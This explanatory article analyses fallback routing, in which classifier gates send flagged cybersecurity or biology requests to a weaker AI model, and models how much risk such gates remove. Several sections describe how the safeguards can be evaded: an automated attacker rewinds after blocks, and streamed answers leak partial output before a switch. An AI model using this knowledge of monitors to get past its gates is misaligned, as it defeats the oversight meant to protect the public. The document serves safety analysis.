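# Fallback routing as a safeguard for deployed AI models: when a safety gate reduces risk and when it moves it elsewhere

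## What is fallback routing, and what problem does it solve?

Fallback routing is a safeguard for AI models in which an automatic check examines each request and sends any it flags to a different, usually weaker, model. Suppose the administrator of a small online shop asks Claude Fable 5, which the American developer Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, to search the shop's login system for weaknesses an intruder could use. The check flags her request, and Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model, answers instead. She sees a notice of the switch, and the reply carries the name of the model that wrote it, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes. Testing the login system is her job, but her request looks much like one an intruder would type.

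In this case Fable 5 is the *primary model*, the one the user asked for, and Opus 4.8 is the *fallback model*, the one that answers when the check flags a request. The check is the *gate*, which determines whether the primary model may answer. Developers build gates out of *classifiers*, smaller automated systems that label a request or an answer as allowed or flagged. A spam filter is a familiar classifier, and gates make the same two kinds of mistakes. A *miss* is a dangerous request that the gate lets through, like a scam that lands in the inbox. A *needless switch* is a safe request that the gate sends to the fallback model, like a job offer that lands in the spam folder. The administrator got a needless switch, and so, it seems, did people who wanted Fable 5 to explain a blood test. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists lab results and symptoms among the everyday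 questions that should fall back far less often after an update that August.

A developer can set its classifiers to flag more harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones slip past. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term *safety margin* for the band of probably harmless requests that the company deliberately flags for this reason. Anthropic made that band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

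One model can be both a primary and a fallback. Opus 5, another Anthropic model, currently answers the biology questions that Fable 5's gate flags. But Opus 5 has its own gate for offensive security work, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, so if someone asks it for a penetration test (a practice attack on a computer system, normally with the owner's consent), Opus 4.8 may answer instead. Opus 5 is the safer choice for biology because it is less capable there, but it is capable enough at cybersecurity to need a gate.

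Sometimes the gate is the main difference between two products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable are the same underlying model. Anyone may use Fable, but an organisation that wants Mythos, which has fewer restrictions, must first apply and pass a check of who it is and what it does. This kind of arrangement is called *trusted access*.

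### Four ways to handle a flagged request

The simplest response is to refuse. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published an example in which a user asks its model GPT-5.5 to write a working demonstration of an attack on a published software flaw, to confirm that a repair holds. The user gets a notice of possible cybersecurity risk, with advice to rephrase the request or apply for trusted access. A refusal means that no model answers, so it suits requests where even a weaker answer would do harm, or where hardly anybody has an honest reason to ask. Opus 5's gate blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning but sends flagged security requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic has not settled on one rule, though. When it launched Fable 5, it also sent suspected distillation, the practice of training a rival model on another model's output, to Opus 4.8.

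Passing the request to a weaker model gives narrower protection, against *uplift*, which is the help a model gives a person beyond what they could get without it. If the fallback model helps an attacker no more than a search engine and other available tools already do, letting it answer adds little danger. The fallback model can still do any harm it is capable of, unless its own safeguards prevent it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic makes a more modest claim, that Opus is a highly capable model with strong safeguards of its own, which may block the request a second time. On that account, the protection comes partly from those safeguards and only partly from Opus 4.8 being weaker.

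OpenAI has also used routing with a different aim, to reach a model meant to be more careful. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, the company announced that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI said its tests showed that such models follow safety guidelines more consistently. In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted that September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch is temporary and applies message by message. The risk here is to the user, who might get a bad answer while in distress. The fallback model need not be less capable than the original, and may well be more capable.

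Finally, a gate can hold a request or action for a person to review. OpenAI advises developers who build on its cybersecurity models to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes until a human approves them, and to "fail closed", which means that nothing goes ahead when review is unavailable. Human approval protects best against actions that are hard to undo, such as an automated agent wiping a database or opening a firewall. It is also slow and costly, so it is practical for a few consequential steps in an agent's work but hardly for every chat message that mentions a virus.

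### Why developers chose the weaker model in 2026

OpenAI was using a form of fallback routing early in the year. In February it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the company's first to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its internal risk scale (Fortune, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with less cyber capability. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic but gave no figure. This early version acted largely on accounts, and developers who lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex could regain it by joining the trusted access programme. OpenAI recognised that the programme would not suit everyone, so it planned to move to checks on single requests in most cases.

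In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its "Mythos-class" models, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software. By June, it wanted to put a model of the same class on general sale. Most uses of such a model, from rewriting old software to reading charts in a financial report, have nothing to do with attacks or pathogens. The danger is confined to a few fields, where many requests are still legitimate. OpenAI lists penetration testing, vulnerability research and malware analysis as *dual use* work, which defenders depend on and attackers can misuse. Anthropic makes the same point about biology. It tested Mythos 5 on a step in designing the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies, and the model outperformed specialised protein models without any training for that task. Anthropic warns that malicious users could use the same ability to help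 design a dangerous virus.

Withholding the model would have denied it to everyone because of those few fields. Refusing every flagged request would have allowed the model's release, but each needless refusal would have left someone like a security engineer or a nurse without an answer. Those refusals would put pressure on the developer to narrow the gate, and a narrower gate misses more of the requests it is meant to catch.

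Fallback routing eases this problem by giving the user a somewhat weaker answer after a false alarm instead of no answer. The developer can then tolerate many more false alarms and set a wide safety margin. This is probably the best explanation of why routing to a weaker model caught on, and Anthropic's account is similar. The company tuned its classifiers conservatively in order to release Fable 5 "both safely and quickly", and it called an answer from Opus 4.8 a far better experience than an outright refusal. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic head of product, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate scientific and security work could be routed to Opus 4.8. The gate also had a commercial benefit, because it allowed Anthropic to sell Fable 5 to the public at double the price of the Opus models.

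In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions the model performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. That figure covers all users, most of whom never ask about exploits or toxins. But Anthropic tells security workers to expect high fallback rates, and it did not recommend Fable 5 or its successor, 5.1, for professional biology research.

Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, still sends blocked security requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and about 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic measured these drops in early testing on three of its products. The company also says the safeguards are as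 robust as before, but the number of blocks does not measure robustness.

### Defence in depth

Both halves of this design have precedents. Stacking imperfect safeguards is called *defence in depth*, and Anthropic uses it for Fable 5. The company trains the model to decline dangerous requests, runs classifiers during the conversation, and afterwards searches its records for patterns of misuse. It concedes that none of these is perfect alone.

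The phrase was originally a military one, and nuclear engineers gave it its modern technical meaning. In a typical power reactor, the ceramic fuel holds most of the radioactive material. The fuel sits in metal tubes inside a sealed cooling circuit, and a containment building surrounds it all. In a 1996 report, an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency set out five levels of protection, ranging from preventing faults to limiting harm to the public after a serious release. Engineers add each level on the assumption that the levels before it will sometimes fail.

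James Reason, a British psychologist who studied industrial and medical accidents, gave the best-known illustration of this idea. He compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. Some holes come from slips by the person at the controls. Others, which Reason called latent conditions, come from decisions that designers or managers made long before. A classifier threshold that a developer sets too loosely would be a latent condition, and it could go unnoticed.

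In the Swiss cheese model, the gate is one slice and the fallback model's own safeguards are another behind it. If both slices have holes in the same places, a problem called *correlated failure*, they provide less protection than two independent layers would.

### The Simplex architecture

The other half of the design, the switch to a less capable substitute, has a close precedent in control engineering. Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes the *Simplex architecture*, in which a complex, high-performance controller runs as long as that is safe, and a simple controller that engineers have good reason to trust takes over when it is not. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral dissertation for a committee that Sha chaired, writes that the combined system keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the complex one. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*,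 a set of University of Illinois lecture slides based on Sha's, labels the simple part "Fallback".

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting method, bubble sort, is correct, and also have a much faster program that nobody has managed to verify. They keep the two apart so that a fault in the fast program cannot damage the slow one. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, and a timer limits how long it may take. If it finishes in time, a checker goes through the result once to confirm that the items are in order. If the fast program is late or its result is wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does.

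A moving aircraft is a harder case, because software often cannot establish whether a steering command is right. Sha's system instead rejects a command if it might take the aircraft outside the range of states in which it stays stable, and allows any other command without establishing that it is right. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller for normal flight and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

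Engineers now use the broader term *runtime assurance* for systems that monitor an unverified component while it operates and override it before it crosses a safety limit. The unverified component can be a person. Since 2014, the US Air Force has flown F-16 fighters with a system that takes control from the pilot when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Sha gives an example even closer to a person typing requests to an AI model, in which a hospital patient presses a button for more morphine and the pump has to be safe no matter how often the patient presses it.

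Fallback routing is structured like Simplex but lacks its guarantee. Sha requires proof that the simple component works correctly and that faults in the complex one cannot corrupt it. The 777's secondary controller was trusted instead because it used the 747's control laws, which pilots had flown with for more than 25 years. Opus 4.8 is itself a large language model. No one has verified it in Sha's sense, and no language model is old enough to have a service record like the 747's.

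The switch is also less dependable. Checking whether a list is in order gives a certain answer, while a classifier's label is an estimate. Some people who write to Fable 5 also try to get past the classifier, whereas a faulty sorting program's errors aren't designed to evade the checker.

The fallback also serves a different purpose in each design. Bubble sort ensures that the system always returns a correctly sorted list. Opus 4.8 limits the help that a flagged user can get from Fable 5. That limit applies only to requests the gate catches, and it depends on what Opus 4.8 can do in the field in question.

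## What happens to a request after the gate flags it?

A gate can flag a request because of text the user never typed. Anthropic runs its classifiers over everything the model reads, including attached files, web search results, the model's memory and material from connected services such as a shared drive. If the shop administrator asks Fable 5 to look for weaknesses in her login system and attaches a server log, code that a past intruder left in the log could trigger the switch by itself. Anthropic also wants its gates for Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5, to use "account trust signals", so two people could type the same sentence and get different treatment.

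The classifiers check the answer too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic employees, describes the company's check against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its *exchange classifier* first checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer alongside the prompt in small batches of tokens (words or parts of words) as the model writes it. Anthropic's previous system used one classifier for the prompt and another that saw only the answer, so it could miss answers that look dangerous only when read with the question. The change increased the computation needed for the safeguard by about 50%.

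### Two stages of detection

Most of that computing goes to harmless conversations. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tried a cascade, in which a small language model screened every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a model three times its size. This sharply reduced the computing needed, but the small model still accounted for about 77% of what remained because it ran on every exchange.

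The next version replaced the small model with a *linear probe*. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read so far. The probe turns them into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, w holds one learned weight for each activation, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The protected model already computes these activations to write an answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues give an example using Google's openly available Gemma 3 models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

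The probe was harder to train because the training labels apply to whole exchanges, but it has to classify an answer while the answer is still being generated. If two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm for that paragraph. The researchers instead gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored highest for harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not stop an answer.

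When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained for this purpose. The final score is a weighted sum, 55% from the probe and 45% from the Haiku classifier. The probe is included in the final score because its mistakes are less similar to the Haiku classifier's than another language model's would be, so the two are less likely to fail together. The probe would be a poor gate alone because it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

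Anthropic measured the finished system on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025 in a *shadow deployment*, which normally means that a new system scores requests without acting on them. Out of every 100,000 requests, the probe sent about 5,500 to the second stage, and the system flagged about 50. The system used 3.5% of the computing the previous safeguard needed, while the cascade of two language models used 27.8%. The cascade had a slightly better flag rate, at 36 requests per 100,000.

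Those 50 flags include correct ones, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic. The figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests got through. It also can't be used to estimate Fable 5's switching rate, because Fable 5's gate covers more subjects and has a deliberately wide safety margin. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 5's gate has the same two-stage design. A probe checks the activations on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges the input and output together.

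### How the category decides which model answers

A flag usually comes with a category. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, lists five: cybersecurity, biology, the development of frontier language models (the most advanced ones, which could compete with Anthropic's own), attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other breaches of the usage policy. Anthropic decides whether to recommend a fallback for each model and category, and the refusal stands if it recommends none.

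Reasoning extraction is the clearest case for refusal. Someone who wants to copy Fable 5's reasoning gains nothing from Opus 4.8's, and an innocent user can usually avoid the flag by changing the prompt. For example, a developer might trigger it by asking for output with a field labelled "reasoning". Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation of the answer instead.

The boundaries within a category also vary by model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that the model is better than Opus 4.8 at finding software flaws but well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic therefore gave Opus 5 the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that anyone may use it to search source code for flaws. The gate still blocks searches of compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most software reaches its users, because attackers more often work from those. Opus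 5 can look for mistakes in the source code of the administrator's login page, but if she asks it to break into the live page, Opus 4.8 may answer instead.

The table shows where Anthropic sends flagged requests and how this changed during 2026.

| Primary model | Category | June 2026 | October–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 (Fable 5 only) | Opus 4.8 |
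| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Biology | Opus 4.8 (Fable 5 only) | Opus 5 |
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Frontier model development | At first, a different kind of safeguard (Fable 5 only) | An Opus model |
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Reasoning extraction | Opus 4.8 (Fable 5 only) | No recommended fallback in the API |
| Opus 5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Not yet released | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | Biology | Not yet released | No switch; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's |
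| Opus 5.5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Not yet released | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | Biology | Not yet released | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Frontier model development | Not yet released | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 and 5.5 | Reasoning extraction | Not yet released | No fallback; outright refusal |

The June column describes a very short period because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after its release, to comply with US export controls. Anthropic restored the model on 1 July.

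Biology requests got a stronger fallback once Opus 5 was available, but cybersecurity requests did not, because Opus 5 has its own cyber gate. Flagged cybersecurity requests therefore went to the same fallback model from Fable 5 through Fable 5.2. If Fable's offensive skill grew over those versions, the fallback fell further behind Fable with each release, and security workers whose requests the gate flagged lost more capability.

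The safeguard for frontier model development did not originally use fallback. Anthropic later revised Fable 5's system card to describe a safeguard that switches to an Opus model, and noted that it no longer differed in nature from the other safeguards. Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about reasoning extraction. In its October help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic still listed such attempts among the requests that may fall back to Opus, but in its November developer guide it recommends no fallback. The policy may have changed between the two dates, or it may differ between the apps and the API, the interface through which developers connect their own software to a model.

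### Switching before, during and after an answer

The switch is simplest when the gate flags a request before the primary model has written anything. Anthropic sends the same request to the fallback model, which answers it. The user waits a little longer because the failed attempt took time.

A flag can also come partway through an answer. Many applications *stream* answers, showing the text as the model writes it. When a streamed answer is flagged, Fable 5's text stays in place, a marker in the data records where it stopped, and Opus 4.8 continues from there. Opus 4.8 receives Fable 5's partial text but not its reasoning or unfinished tool calls. If the developer has asked for the whole answer at once, the API omits the partial text, and Opus 4.8 starts again without seeing it.

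The streamed version gives weaker protection because the user keeps whatever Fable 5 wrote before the flag, and Opus 4.8 can build on the stronger model's opening. If the hard part of a task is choosing the right approach, and Fable 5 has already explained it, a late switch removes much less uplift than an early one. Checking the answer token by token should keep these fragments short, and it would be useful for Anthropic to publish how long they are in practice.

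The fallback model may decline as well. Developers can name up to three fallback models, which the API tries in order. If all of them decline, the user gets the last refusal. In Anthropic's apps, if Opus 4.8 also blocks the request, the user can edit the message and try again.

Heavy traffic can also prevent a fallback. If the fallback model is overloaded, or the customer has reached its usage limit for that model, the API skips the attempt and returns the original refusal, sometimes with the name of a model to try directly. Anthropic warns developers to reserve enough capacity, or "fallbacks degrade to refusals under load." This failure is at least safe, because the flagged request does not go back to Fable 5 when Opus 4.8 is short of capacity. If Fable 5 itself is overloaded, the developer gets an ordinary error, because only a safety flag triggers a fallback.

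After a switch, the API sends later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, which Anthropic calls *sticky routing*. The flagged message is still part of the conversation, so if each turn went to Fable 5 first, its gate would probably flag the message again, and each attempt would take time and cost money. To recognise the conversation, Anthropic stores a hash, a short code computed from the text so far, and the name of the model that answered. It does not store the messages for this purpose. The routing is "best-effort", so the API may try Fable 5 again at any time.

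In the apps, the conversation stays on the fallback model until the user switches back. When they do, the gate may flag the old message again. If the administrator next asks for an email telling customers about maintenance, Opus 4.8 writes that too. A developer using the API gets no new marker on these later turns, because no model declined them, and has to check the model name in the response to see which model answered.

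### Apps switch by default, but the API does not

Anthropic turns on automatic switching by default in its own apps, including the Claude website and the programming tool Claude Code. If a user turns it off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can either rewrite the request for the original model or send it unchanged to a weaker one.

Developers who use the API have to set up fallback themselves, and this is still true for Anthropic's newest Fable model, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*. The simplest method is a single setting that lets Anthropic choose the fallback for each category. If no fallback is set up, a flagged request returns a refusal.

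That refusal arrives with status code 200, the code for a successful request, so a monitoring system that counts errors will miss it. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to set an alert for any gap between the two.

Even a careful developer can leave some requests without a fallback. The fallback setting doesn't carry over to calls that an agent's tools make to other models, so an agent that delegates to subagents needs fallback on each one. Batches of requests that run in the background can't use Anthropic's automatic retry, and neither can Claude Haiku 5.5, so the developer has to arrange a retry on another model for both.

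Forgetting the fallback setting makes a product less useful but no more dangerous, since the gate still stops the primary model. It also weakens Anthropic's case for a wide safety margin, because users then get no answer when the gate flags a harmless request.

### How OpenAI's approach changed

OpenAI's gate for GPT-5.3-Codex also had two stages. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that determines only whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity, whereas Anthropic's probe looks for signs of harm from the start. If the conversation does concern cybersecurity, a reasoning model sorts the content into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use or harmful action. OpenAI's design therefore sends even a student's question about passwords to the second stage. This probably takes more compute, but it leaves every judgement about danger to the stronger model.

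OpenAI set the first stage to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. It tested the second stage, a reasoning model, on examples chosen to be hard, including borderline cases and attacks that had fooled an earlier version. The reasoning model caught 77.8% of the user prompts and 88.8% of the model responses that it should have flagged. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that were correct, was 37.1% for prompts and 24.1% for responses, so about three in four flagged responses were false alarms. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to catch more dangerous exchanges. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and the error rates are probably higher on the hard examples than on ordinary traffic.

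A flag could trigger a switch to GPT-5.2, and it also counted towards a record of the account's behaviour, which could lead to a warning, a loss of advanced cyber capabilities or a ban. An account-level record can reveal a campaign spread over many mild-looking requests. But a developer who loses access to the stronger model may lose it for harmless work too. Anthropic's sticky routing has a similar effect, but only within one conversation.

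The switch was not always easy to see, either. When OpenAI first described the rerouting, only a test version of its command-line tool displayed a notice, and the company promised notices in its other products within days. Until then, developers could find the name of the responding model in their API logs.

By late June, OpenAI had introduced a different response for GPT-5.6. According to an OpenAI help page, the company may hold back an answer while it runs an additional automated check. If the answer passes, it continues as normal; otherwise, the user sees a message that the content can't be shown. During the wait, the user may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that skips this check. OpenAI says this control will not silently switch models.

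This partly reverses Anthropic's trade-off. A user whose legitimate request looks suspicious waits longer but can still get the stronger model's answer, or can use the weaker model to avoid the wait. After an account makes many potentially risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily check everything it sends to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, even questions unrelated to cybersecurity or biology.

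In the API, OpenAI now restricts access instead of rerouting requests. Its guide *Cybersecurity checks*, as of late November, covers models that OpenAI rates "high" or "critical" for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend access to the model, and requests then return a "cyber_policy" error. The suspension lasts up to seven days unless the customer appeals successfully. It can cover the customer's whole organisation, but if the customer gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may block only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

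For customers who have arranged for their data not to be retained, OpenAI also blocks individual requests, and the error can arrive in the middle of a streamed answer. Anthropic's API can switch to Opus 4.8 at that point, but OpenAI's guide offers no substitute model. A developer who wants one has to write the retry and decide which weaker model is safe enough to use.

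## How much risk does a gate remove?

A gate that catches 95% of dangerous requests does not remove 95% of the danger, because another model still answers them. To calculate how much it removes for a single request, let hP be the *expected harm* if the primary model answers and hF the expected harm if the fallback model answers. Expected harm is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of $10,000 in damage counts as $100. Let r be 1 if the gate routes the request to the fallback model and 0 if the request goes to the primary model.

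Without a gate, the request's expected harm is hP. With a gate, it is:

r × hF + (1 − r) × hP

This comes to hF for a routed request and hP for any other. Subtracting it from hP gives the harm that the gate removes from that request. Averaging over all requests gives the central formula:

risk removed = average of r × (hP − hF)

The risk a gate removes per request is the primary model's expected harm minus the fallback model's, summed over the requests the gate routes and divided by the number of all requests, routed or not.

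A request the gate misses adds nothing to this average, because r is 0, and still does its full harm. When the gate catches a request, the contribution is only the primary model's harm minus the fallback model's, so any harm the fallback model can do remains. If the fallback model behaves worse than the primary model, this difference is negative and the switch adds harm.

### A worked example

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. Each dangerous request causes 100 units of harm if the primary model answers and 40 if the fallback model does. The other 999,900 cause no harm with either model. The gate flags 95% of the dangerous requests and 2% of the safe ones.

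Without the gate, total harm is 100 × 100 = 10,000 units. With it, the five missed requests cause 500 units and the 95 caught requests cause 95 × 40 = 3,800, for a total of 4,300, a 57% reduction.

When every dangerous request does the same harm, as here, the formula shortens to:

share of harm removed = catch rate × (1 − hF/hP)

In the example, that is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. The next table changes only the harm that the fallback model does.

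| Fallback model's harm per dangerous request | Total harm with the gate | Change from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equivalent to a refusal) | 500 | −95% |
| 40 | 4,300 | −57% |
| 80 | 8,100 | −19% |
| 120 | 11,900 | +19% |

If the fallback model's harm doubles from 40 to 80, the gate removes only a third as much harm as before. A better gate can't make up for this, because even one that caught every dangerous request would remove only 20% of the harm, compared with 60% when the fallback is at 40. In the original example, raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% would increase the harm removed from 57% to about 59%, while lowering the fallback model's harm from 40 to 30 would increase it to about 67%. A developer with a good gate may therefore gain more from making the fallback model safer than from improving the gate.

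The gate also diverts 19,998 safe requests, so only 95 of its 20,093 flags, or about 1 in 212, are correct. The gate flags only 2% of safe requests, but safe requests outnumber dangerous ones by almost 10,000 to 1.

The example assumes that those diverted requests do no harm. They may do some, because a weaker model can miss a program flaw that the stronger one would have fixed. If each needless diversion caused 0.1 units of extra harm, the total would be about 2,000 units, and the gate's net benefit would fall from 5,700 to 3,700. At about 0.29 units each, the benefit would disappear.

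The example also treats every dangerous request as equally harmful. Suppose instead that 95 of them cause 20 units of harm each and the other five cause 1,620 each, for the same total of 10,000. A gate that catches the 95 mild requests and misses the five serious ones still has a 95% catch rate, but it removes only 19% of the harm. This is a realistic worry because the people planning the worst attacks have the most reason to disguise their requests and to keep trying after a block.

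### Fable 5's scores with and without its gate

Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 make it possible to put real numbers into the formula, at least roughly. Mythos 5 is Fable 5 without the cyber gate, so its score can stand in for hP. Opus 4.8, the fallback model, can stand in for hF. Anthropic's system card of June 2026 compares them on four evaluations, all of which Anthropic ran itself:

- **Firefox 147** gives the model crashes that an earlier Claude model found in the Firefox browser and asks for a working attack. The test setup lacks some of the browser's normal defences.
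- **ExploitBench** uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It counts how many of 16 steps the model completes on the way from triggering a crash to running code of its choice.
- **OSS-Fuzz** asks the model to find flaws in fully patched open-source software, with no hints, and to start building an attack from them.
- **CyberGym** gives the model a description of a known flaw in open-source software and asks it to reproduce the flaw.

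The last column of the table shows the share of harm a perfect gate would remove if harm were proportional to the score. It is the difference between the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 scores, divided by the Mythos 5 score.

| Evaluation and measure | Mythos 5, no cyber gate | Fable 5, blocking mode | Opus 4.8, the fallback | Most a perfect gate could remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: working attack | 88.4% | 0 | 8.8% | 90% |
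| ExploitBench: average steps, out of 16 | 10.75 | No score; 407 of 410 runs flagged | 5.56 | 48% |
| OSS-Fuzz: a more serious flaw, which lets the model write to memory | 32.4% | 0 | 18.2% | 44% |
| OSS-Fuzz: any crash | 80.0% | 0 | 61.5% | 23% |
| CyberGym: known flaw reproduced | 83.8% | 0 | 78.1% | 7% |

The results vary so much because Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely turned that into a full attack. On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5 reached the top grade on 13 targets and Opus 4.8 on none. So this fallback removes much of the help an attacker would get with building an attack, but little of the help with reproducing a known flaw.

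The zeros come from a chart in Anthropic's launch announcement. Anthropic ran Fable 5 in *blocking mode* for these evaluations, meaning that a flagged request gets no answer from any model. The security company Endor Labs lists the evaluations as Firefox, OSS-Fuzz, CyberGym and CyScenarioBench. *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, by the cloud storage company Box, gives Fable 5's score as 0.0 on all four. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in these runs, so the zeros show only that the gate detects undisguised attack work.

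The blocking-mode results don't show how much help a user of Fable 5 can get. In blocking mode hF is 0, as with a refusal, but the ordinary apps pass the request to Opus 4.8. Counting that fallback makes a fairly small difference on the Firefox test, where the gate removes 90% of the measured capability instead of all of it, but a large difference on CyberGym, where the gate removes only 7%.

Anthropic published no cyber scores for Fable 5 with fallback switched on. It reasoned that the classifiers fire consistently on every cyber evaluation it ran, so Fable 5 with fallback must perform almost identically to Opus 4.8. This reasoning is convincing when the gate flags a request at once, but an ExploitBench run could last 300 turns, and the gate took 27 turns on average to flag one. The zeros in blocking mode suggest that Fable 5's work before the flag earns no points by itself. As with any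 late switch, though, that work might help Opus 4.8 do better than it would from a fresh start. Running ExploitBench with fallback on would show whether it does. The reasoning also doesn't apply to the three runs that the gate never flagged, in which the user had Fable 5 throughout.

Blocking and fallback also need to be considered separately in tests where someone tries to get past the gate. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns on a short cyber task and rewind the conversation after a block. It completed 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7, both under their default safeguards. The 5% is good evidence that the gate is hard to evade. But Anthropic chose tasks that models comparable to Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so an equally persistent user whom the gate sends to Opus 4.8 may well finish the task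 there. For these tasks, 57% is probably a better guide to what a user of the whole product can do. Anthropic notes that some of the tasks are simple and dual use, which limits how much harm that 57% represents.

All these comparisons use test scores as a rough measure of harm. For ExploitBench, Anthropic also turned off Opus 4.8's own safeguards, so hF may be lower in real use than the scores suggest.

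### Why a stronger fallback leaves more risk

In June, Anthropic described the fallback in its apps as the most recent Opus model, then Opus 4.8. A month later it released Opus 5. If the company had applied that description literally, flagged cybersecurity requests would have gone to a much more capable model.

The security company MindFort has collected Anthropic's scores for Opus 5. The model produced a working attack in 52.4% of Firefox trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. It completed 10.14 steps on ExploitBench, compared with 10.80 for Mythos 5 in the same comparison, and found flaws in 79.4% of OSS-Fuzz targets, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. If Opus 5 answered the flagged requests without a gate of its own, the most risk that Fable 5's gate could remove would fall from 90% to 41% on Firefox, from 48% to 6% on ExploitBench, and from 23% to under 1% for finding flaws on OSS-Fuzz.

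In the worked example, the remaining risk depends on how capable the fallback is, even when the gate makes the same decisions. If the fallback had Opus 4.8's share of the primary model's ability in the Firefox figures, it would do about 10 units of harm per request, and total harm with the gate would be 1,450. With Opus 5's share, it would do about 59 units per request, and the total would be about 6,100.

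Opus 5 achieved full attacks on only four OSS-Fuzz targets, against 13 for Mythos 5. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's commentary on the model's system card, reports that Opus 5 is close to Mythos 5 on two attack-building tests when both have two hours, but falls behind when they have six. So hF/hP depends on the pair of models, the task, and how long the user lets the model work.

Developers can increase this risk without meaning to. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic withheld cyber-focused training from Opus 5, but that the model's cyber skills still rose as its general abilities improved. A developer that always falls back to its latest second-best model should therefore expect hF to grow with each generation. Anthropic avoided this for cybersecurity by continuing to use Opus 4.8 as the fallback.

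When the fallback is fixed, a gate appears to improve as the primary model becomes more dangerous. Suppose the primary model's harm per request rises from 100 to 150 units while the fallback's stays at 40. The gate now removes 70% of the harm instead of 57%, but total harm with the gate rises from 4,300 to 4,550 because each miss is worse. This is relevant to Fable 5.1 because Anthropic reports that the ungated version, Mythos 5.1, matches or exceeds Mythos 5 on its internal cyber tests.

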